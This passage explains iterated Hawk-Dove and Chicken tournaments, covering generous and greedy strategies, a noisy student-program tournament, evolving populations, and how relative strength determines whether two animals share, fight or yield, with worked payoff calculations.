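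Forgiveness, by contrast, matters more as fights become more harmful. In the printed contest between Tit for Tat and Joss, both defected in 176 rounds. Neither program's moves depend on the payoffs, so the same moves can be rescored as Hawk-Dove. Tit for Tat's total of 236 becomes 233.5 with V = 5 and C = 3, and −382.5 with V = 5 and C = 10. A player that ignored Joss's defections would average about 540 points with Axelrod's payoffs and 450 in either Hawk-Dove game. But Joss would then do better than by always cooperating, with 640 points instead of 600 in Axelrod's game and 550 instead of 500 in Hawk-Dove. Complete forgiveness therefore helps the forgiving player but encourages more players like Joss. A strategy like Borufsen's, which retaliates but can end a feud, mostly avoids both long feuds and rewarding defection.

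In both games, an envious player, one that tries to beat each opponent, usually collects fewer points. But the successful strategies in Glynatsi and colleagues' tournaments seem to exploit weak opponents and cooperate with strong ones, while strategies that try to exploit everyone do badly. Extort-2 couldn't switch to cooperation when it met a strong opponent. In the ecological version, exploiting weak opponents helps only until they die out, which happens when fights do little harm. When fights do serious harm, Always Dove survives alongside Always Hawk, so there are always weak opponents left to exploit.

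Clarity helped Tit for Tat because opponents such as Downing could learn that attacking it would lower their own scores. Always Hawk is at least as easy to recognize. With Axelrod's payoffs, an opponent that recognizes it fights back, and both get 1 point a round. When fighting back scores worse than giving way, an opponent that recognizes Always Hawk and maximizes only its own score gives way, so predictability helps Always Hawk too.

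## Tournaments scored with Hawk-Dove payoffs

In Axelrod's game, fighting a persistent attacker always scores more than yielding to it. Carlsson and Johansson (1997), in *An Iterated Hawk-and-Dove Game*, studied repeated Hawk-Dove, where yielding can score more. They wrote for a workshop on software agents, which are programs that act for their owners and may compete for the same resource. *Game Theory and Agents*, from the same line of work, treats repeated Hawk-Dove as a mixture of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which arises when fights do little harm, and Chicken, which arises when they do great harm. It also examines a range of games between the two and finds that Chicken favors cooperative strategies over defecting ones more than the Prisoner's Dilemma does.

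### Generous and greedy strategies

Johansson, Carlsson and Boman (1999), in *Modeling Strategies as Generous and Greedy in Prisoner's Dilemma Like Games*, entered 15 strategies in a round robin and then in a population tournament similar to Axelrod's ecological one. They ran both tournaments with each of four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, a coordination game (where players gain by matching each other's moves) and the "compromise dilemma", a close relative of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

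They classified strategies by how often each exploits its opponents, which in Hawk-Dove means playing Hawk while the opponent plays Dove. A *greedy* strategy exploits its opponents more often than they exploit it, a *generous* one less often, and an *even-matched* one about equally often. Always Hawk is greedy because no opponent can exploit it, and Always Dove is generous because it never exploits anyone. Tit for Tat is even-matched, or very slightly generous, because an opponent can exploit it at most one more time than it exploits that opponent. Greed and generosity cancel out over the whole field because each time one strategy exploits, another is exploited.

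In the round robins, greedy strategies did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma and generous ones did better in Chicken. This did not surprise Johansson and colleagues, because their strategies responded only to the opponent's moves, not to the payoffs. Any two strategies therefore make the same moves against each other whichever game they play, apart from any random choices, and only the points differ.

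With Hawk-Dove payoffs, a short formula explains the pattern. Let g be the share of rounds in which a player exploits its opponent, minus the share in which its opponent exploits it. Let f be the share of rounds in which both play Hawk. Sharing brings V/2. Exploiting the opponent brings V/2 more than that, being exploited brings V/2 less, and a fight brings C/2 less. The player's average payoff per round is therefore

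V/2 + gV/2 − fC/2.

A strategy's score rises with its greed, g, in proportion to V and falls with its share of fights in proportion to C. A greedy strategy outscores a generous one if V times its lead in g is larger than C times its extra share of fights.

Suppose a tournament has three entrants, Always Hawk, Tit for Tat and Always Dove. Each plays the other two and a copy of itself, in contests long enough that the first round doesn't matter.

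| | g | f | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Hawk | 1/3 | 2/3 | (2V − C)/3 |
| Tit for Tat | 0 | 1/3 | V/2 − C/6 |
| Always Dove | −1/3 | 0 | V/3 |

Always Hawk, Tit for Tat and Always Dove all average V/3 when C equals V. When C is lower than V, Always Hawk comes first, Tit for Tat second and Always Dove last. When C is higher, Always Dove and Always Hawk swap places. Adding other strategies would change the value of C at which the order reverses. For example, if most entrants yielded, Always Hawk could win even with C above V, because it would rarely have to fight.

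*Game Theory and Agents* also formulates a "no free lunch" theorem for game theory, named after computer science results showing that no method is best for every problem. The three-strategy example illustrates the idea, since changing C alone turns the winner into the loser.

The population tournaments had different results. In three of the four games, strategies that had been generous in the original field were the most successful. Johansson and colleagues point out that a winner in a population tournament has to do well against copies of itself, because it will meet many of them, and has to resist invasion by its rivals.

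The labels are given for strategies "in the original field" because a strategy's label depends on its opponents. Once Always Hawk has died out, no remaining strategy exploits Always Dove, so it becomes even-matched. A greedy strategy also becomes even-matched when there are no strategies left for it to exploit, though its f may rise.

The exception was the compromise dilemma, where two greedy strategies took over almost the whole population. The round robin for that game had favored Anti Tit-for-Tat, which does the opposite of what its opponent did last. Bully follows the same rule after its opening attack. In Hawk-Dove, this rule does poorly against itself, because two such players that open with the same move alternate between sharing and fighting, averaging V/2 − C/4 each per round.

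### When opponents learn to give way

A later tournament is evidence against the idea that Chicken favors generous strategies. For *Symbolic Noise Detection in the Noisy Iterated Chicken Game* (2007), Au, Kraus and Nau collected 37 programs from students in an artificial intelligence class. A program scored 5 for attacking a peaceful opponent, 4 for sharing, 3 for yielding and 0 for fighting. Subtracting 3 from each payoff gives 2, 1, 0 and −3, which is Hawk-Dove with V = 2 and C = 8. The payoffs below are on this scale.

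Each contest lasted 300 rounds, though the students knew only that there would be at least 50. Every move had a 10% chance of turning into the other move. Each program received its opponent's actual move, but no signal when its own move had changed. Every program played every other program and a copy of itself, and Au and colleagues repeated the whole tournament 1,000 times.

The highest-scoring programs tended to be those that chose Hawk most often, and they chose it largely regardless of what their opponents did. Au and colleagues describe the low scorers as programs that tried to play fairly. Their explanation is that opponents usually yield to a frequent attacker because they lose much more by fighting it than by yielding.

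If one program always chooses Hawk and its opponent always chooses Dove, the attacker averages 1.44 points a round and the opponent −0.16, after allowing for accidents on both sides. Two programs that always choose Dove average 0.96 each, so the attacker gains almost half a point a round as long as its opponent keeps choosing Dove. If both always choose Hawk, they average −2.24 each.

Most did. The next table shows what the programs chose before accidents changed some of their moves.

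| Choices in a round | Share of rounds |
|---|---|
| Both chose Dove | 38% |
| One chose Hawk and the other Dove | 60% |
| Both chose Hawk | 2% |

One program chose Hawk and the other Dove in 60% of rounds, with each player the attacker in 30%. Au and colleagues stress that joint cooperation was more common than either of these two outcomes taken separately. After a round in which the programs chose different moves, they made the same choices again 85% of the time. The program that had yielded chose Hawk in the next round only 3% of the time, whereas a Tit for Tat player would have done so about 90% of the time. The two swapped roles in fewer than 1% of cases, even though taking turns earns as much as sharing in this game.

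Because one side usually gave way, the programs could attack often without fighting much. Accidents raised the share of Hawk moves from 32% to about 36%, above the 25% (V/C) of the one-round mixture. If players had chosen Hawk independently at that rate, about 13% of rounds would have been fights. The figures in the table imply that only 7.4% were, and in more than three quarters of those fights at least one Hawk move was an accident.

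The average payoff was 0.70 a round. Two Tit for Tat players in the same conditions would average only 0.02, because their mistakes would cause so many fights.

These results are compatible with those of Johansson and colleagues. A player gains by attacking if its opponent plays Dove more than 1 − V/C of the time, here 75%. Many of the students' programs played Dove more often than that, so greed raised g without raising f much. Greedy programs gain less against rules that keep retaliating.

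The high scorers might not have kept their lead in an evolving population, where persistent attackers would meet each other more often and score −2.24 a round when they did. If the only strategies were Always Hawk and Always Dove, Always Hawk would settle at about 19% of the population. Accidents would then raise the share of Hawk moves to exactly 25%, as in the one-round mixture.

Au and colleagues had designed the tournament to test a filter for accidents, a short program that can change what a player sees of its opponent's moves. The filter looks for regularities in the opponent's play, such as always choosing Dove after both have played Dove. If the opponent has responded the same way on the last three such occasions and then plays something else, the filter treats the exception as an accident and shows the player the expected move instead. It made about 25 corrections per contest, of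 which 18 were right.

Filtering, which helps players recognize accidents, raised its users' average payoff only slightly, from 0.70 to 0.74. Rounds in which both players shared by choosing Dove fell from 38% to 33%, while rounds in which the player with the filter attacked and its opponent yielded rose from 30% to 36%. The filter made it easier to settle into a stable relationship, but in this field that often meant one player exploiting the other.

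### Longer memories in an evolving population

*Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (Li, Deb Nath and Al-amin, 2026) also simulates players that make mistakes, but lets the population evolve. Its ten strategies include Tit for Tat, Always Hawk, Always Dove, Grim, Pavlov and Contrite Tit for Tat. Three others respond to the last two rounds instead of one: Tit for Two Tats, a two-round version of Pavlov, and a version of Grim that tolerates one attack. Players meet a sample of opponents in each generation, and the higher scorers leave more offspring. The framework can also include players that learn by trial and error which move scores best after each combination of moves.

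Li and colleagues report that longer memories were an advantage in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in other games, including a version of Chicken that they call Snowdrift/Hawk-Dove. Most of the detailed results concern the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the three strategies with two-round memories together made up 61% of the population at an error rate of 2%. Cooperation collapsed when errors exceeded about 15%.

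That game gives 4 points for attacking a Dove, 3 for sharing, 1 for yielding and 0 for fighting. Subtracting 1 from each leaves 3, 2, 0 and −1, which match the payoffs of a Hawk-Dove game with V = 3 and C = 5, except that sharing gives 2 instead of 1.5. The extra half point makes steady sharing better than taking turns attacking and yielding, so forgiveness has an advantage it lacks in plain Hawk-Dove.

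After an accidental attack, two Tit for Tat players take turns attacking each other and average 2.5 points each per round on the original scale. Two Tit for Two Tats players return to sharing immediately and get 3 points each per round.

Against Always Hawk, Tit for Two Tats also scores one point more than Tit for Tat, because it yields in the first two rounds rather than just the first. It has this advantage in any game where yielding to a Hawk scores more than fighting back. The half-point bonus also protects Tit for Tat against players that alternate between the two moves. Tit for Tat resists every rival in this game if w is at least 1/2 and there are no mistakes, according to the conditions for collective stability.

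### Sixteen strategies at three costs

Hall and colleagues used Hawk-Dove payoffs throughout and varied the cost of fighting. They included nine simple strategies, among them Always Hawk, Always Dove and Tit for Tat, and seven informed strategies, which account for each animal's chance of winning a fight. Each contest lasted 1,000 rounds, and each round counted 0.995 times as much as the one before. They simulated 10,000 contests for every pair of strategies, at cost ratios of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.3.

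The resource is worth 1 in each round. A fight can cost the winner something as well as the loser, and the cost ratio here covers both. If one animal is stronger, it gains by fighting exactly what the weaker one loses, so averaging over both animals gives (V − C)/2 per fight, as for equals. These are the average payoffs for a whole contest, with the first-named strategy receiving the payoff:

| | Cost ratio 0.3 | Cost ratio 0.7 | Cost ratio 1.3 |
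|---|---|---|---|
| Always Hawk against itself | 69.5 | 29.7 | −29.7 |
| Always Hawk against Tit for Tat | 70.1 | 30.6 | −28.7 |
| Tit for Tat against Always Hawk | 69.2 | 29.7 | −29.7 |
| Tit for Tat against itself | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| Always Dove against Always Hawk | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(In two of their payoff tables, the row for Always Dove carries the label for Always Hawk. Its payoff of 0 against Always Hawk identifies it.)

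The totals follow from the discounting. The weights of the 1,000 rounds add up to

(1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰)/(1 − 0.995) = 198.7,

so two players that share throughout get half of that each, or 99.3. Letting the contest go on for ever would raise the sum of the weights only to 200.

In a population of Tit for Tat players, an Always Hawk player earns far less than the residents at every cost ratio. It gains only half a point from its first, unopposed attack, but loses about 29 points by fighting when the cost ratio is 0.3, 69 when it is 0.7 and 128 when it is 1.3. These contests are much longer than the minimum length at which Tit for Tat keeps Always Hawk out.

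The table shows less clearly whether Tit for Tat can invade Always Hawk. That depends on comparing the payoffs in the first and third rows, which differ only because Tit for Tat yields in the first round. In theory, yielding loses it 0.35 points at the lowest cost and 0.15 at the middle cost, but gains it 0.15 at the highest. The simulated averages show only the first of these differences.

The reason is sampling noise. Even if all the animals were equally strong, luck in the fights would typically shift an average over 10,000 contests by about 0.1 at the highest cost, so a difference of 0.15 between two such averages is within the likely error. The tie at 29.7 is therefore not evidence that Tit for Tat can drift into Always Hawk when the cost of fighting is low, and the tie at −29.7 is not evidence that it can't invade when the cost is high. The exact calculation shows whether Tit for Tat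 can do either.

When fights do little harm, Tit for Tat can't spread from a single player, but it can spread from a small share of the population. If Tit for Tat and Always Hawk are the only strategies and animals meet at random, Tit for Tat takes over from any starting share above 1.2% at a cost ratio of 0.3, or above 0.2% at a ratio of 0.7.

The field contained no Suspicious Tit for Tat and no player that alternates between Hawk and Dove. Either would have earned 99.6 against Tit for Tat players, who earn 99.3 against each other. Pairs that take turns playing Hawk never fight, so luck could not have hidden this difference. The invasion would have changed little, because Suspicious Tit for Tat would settle at less than 1% of the population at any of the three costs. Even without these two strategies, Tit for Tat is not an ESS in this field, because Always Dove ties with it.

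### When one animal is stronger

At all three costs, the only pure ESS that Hall and colleagues found was an informed strategy that shares, fights or yields according to the relative strength of the two animals.

They found that animals using this strategy share only if each has a chance of winning between about 36% and 64% when fights are least harmful, and between 40% and 60% at the middle level of harm. At the highest level, the animals never share. The range narrows as fights become more harmful, even though harmful fights are a good reason to keep the peace. Looking separately at what the stronger and the weaker animal want explains why.

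Let p be the stronger animal's chance of winning, and let the winner of a fight pay a and the loser b. Two conditions have to hold for lasting peace between animals that know p:

- The stronger animal must prefer sharing to fighting in every round, so p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b must be less than 1/2.
- The weaker animal must prefer fighting to yielding, so (1 − p)(1 − a) − pb must be greater than 0.

The second condition is needed because the stronger animal can take everything if it knows its rival will give way, so the weaker animal gets a share only if it is willing to fight for one.

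If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, 0.6 or 1.2, the costs add up to the three cost ratios, and the conditions give the reported ranges. The table shows what happens as the stronger animal's chance of winning rises from 50%.

| Cost ratio | They share | Both fight in every round | The weaker animal yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | up to 64% | 64% to 82% | above 82% |
| 0.7 | up to 60% | never | above 60% |
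| 1.3 | never | never | always |

At the lowest cost, an animal that wins 70% of its fights expects 0.57 from a fight, more than the 0.5 it would get by sharing. Its rival expects 0.13, more than the 0 it would get by yielding, so neither has a reason to stop and they fight in every round. Together they get 0.7 a round from a resource worth 1. At the middle cost, the weaker animal expects −0.15 from a fight, so it yields and the stronger one takes the whole resource without fighting. The stronger animal expects only 0.45 from a fight at this cost, so it would have preferred sharing to fighting.

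(The appendix in which Hall and colleagues derive these conditions prints the inequality for continual fighting the wrong way round.)

Sharing therefore ends for different reasons at different costs. At a ratio of 0.3, it ends because the stronger animal would rather fight. At 0.7, it ends because the weaker animal is no longer willing to fight. At 1.3, even an animal with a 49% chance of winning would, on average, lose more than it gained by fighting, and so would its slightly stronger rival. The two can still use relative strength to settle which of them gives way, just as animals use order of arrival under the Bourgeois strategy.

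With this kind of dominance, two animals that both know their relative strength and act on it never need to fight at the two higher costs. On average they earn as much as a pair of Always Dove players, though the stronger one may get everything. At the lowest cost, knowing their strengths leads some pairs to fight for the whole contest.

Always Hawk cannot invade a population like this when fights are costly. Residents yield to a stronger Always Hawk player just as they would to a stronger resident, but a weaker Always Hawk player keeps fighting when a resident would yield. At a cost ratio of 1.3, an Always Hawk player with a 30% chance of winning expects −0.57 a round, while a resident in its place would yield and get 0.

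### How far retaliation deters a stronger rival

The second condition assumes that the weaker animal fights only when it benefits from fighting. But Grim carries out its threat however much this harms it, so it can protect sharing over a wider range than the informed strategy does.

Against Always Hawk, Grim plays exactly as Tit for Tat does, so it resists Always Hawk by the same large margins. A rival that knows its own strength is harder to resist, because it can choose to attack only the Grim players it expects to beat. Under the first condition, the attacker gains only if it wins more than about 64% of its fights at the lowest cost, 73% at the middle cost and 81% at the highest.

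At the lowest cost, an attacker that wins 80% of its fights expects 0.68 per round of fighting, or 135 over the whole contest, compared with 99.3 from sharing. At the highest cost, it expects 0.48 a round, slightly less than from sharing, so Grim's retaliation is just enough to deter it. The Grim player would lose 0.78 a round by retaliating, and it would have to do so against Always Hawk, which can't be deterred. An animal that acted on its chances of winning would yield instead of fighting back.

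At a cost ratio of 1.3, a Grim player keeps half the resource against a stronger attacker that weighs its prospects and has less than an 81% chance of winning, while an informed animal in the same position gets nothing. Grim has this advantage only while most stronger animals are attackers of that kind.

Hall and colleagues also report a stable mixture of 87% Pavlov and 13% Modified Pavlov. Pavlov repeats moves that score well and changes those that don't, and Modified Pavlov is a variant of that rule. Such a mixture is stable only against the other strategies on the list, and the exact percentages also depend on those strategies.

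### Learning who is stronger

Animals can't always judge a rival's strength by sight, so Hall and colleagues also tested learning strategies. Unlike Always Hawk, these strategies use early fights to learn the opponent's strength, then settle into a stable relationship with it.

How long should an animal go on fighting? Suppose it has a 70% chance of winning against half of its possible rivals and a 30% chance against the other half. If it loses the first fight, there is now a 70% chance that this rival is the stronger one. Its overall chance of winning the next fight is

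0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%.

With the costs of a and b used above, and counting only the next round, another fight is worth 0.26 at the lowest cost ratio, 0.03 at the middle one and −0.32 at the highest. The animal should therefore yield at once at the highest ratio and fight again at the other two. After a second defeat, its chance of winning drops to 36% and fighting is worth −0.06 at the middle ratio, so it should give up there too. At the lowest ratio, it should keep fighting even if it is certain that its rival is stronger, because it still has a 30% chance of winning, which makes each round worth 0.13.

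Each fight also helps an animal judge its rival, and a correct judgment is useful for the rest of the contest. In contests this long, getting that information reduces the total payoff only slightly. At the highest cost ratio, a fight leaves the two animals with 0.65 less on average than dividing the resource peacefully. One fight at the start reduces their average total from 99.3 to 98.7, and ten fights reduce it to 93.

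A single fight often fails to show which animal is stronger, though. If one animal wins 70% of the time, the weaker one wins 30% of first fights, a majority of three fights 22% of the time, and a majority of nine only 10% of the time. Under the First Fight strategy, the loser of the first fight yields for good, so the stronger animal would have a 30% chance of permanently giving way to a rival it could usually beat. A learner that fights a few more rounds before settling makes this mistake less often, but it suffers more injuries against an Always Hawk player, which never yields.
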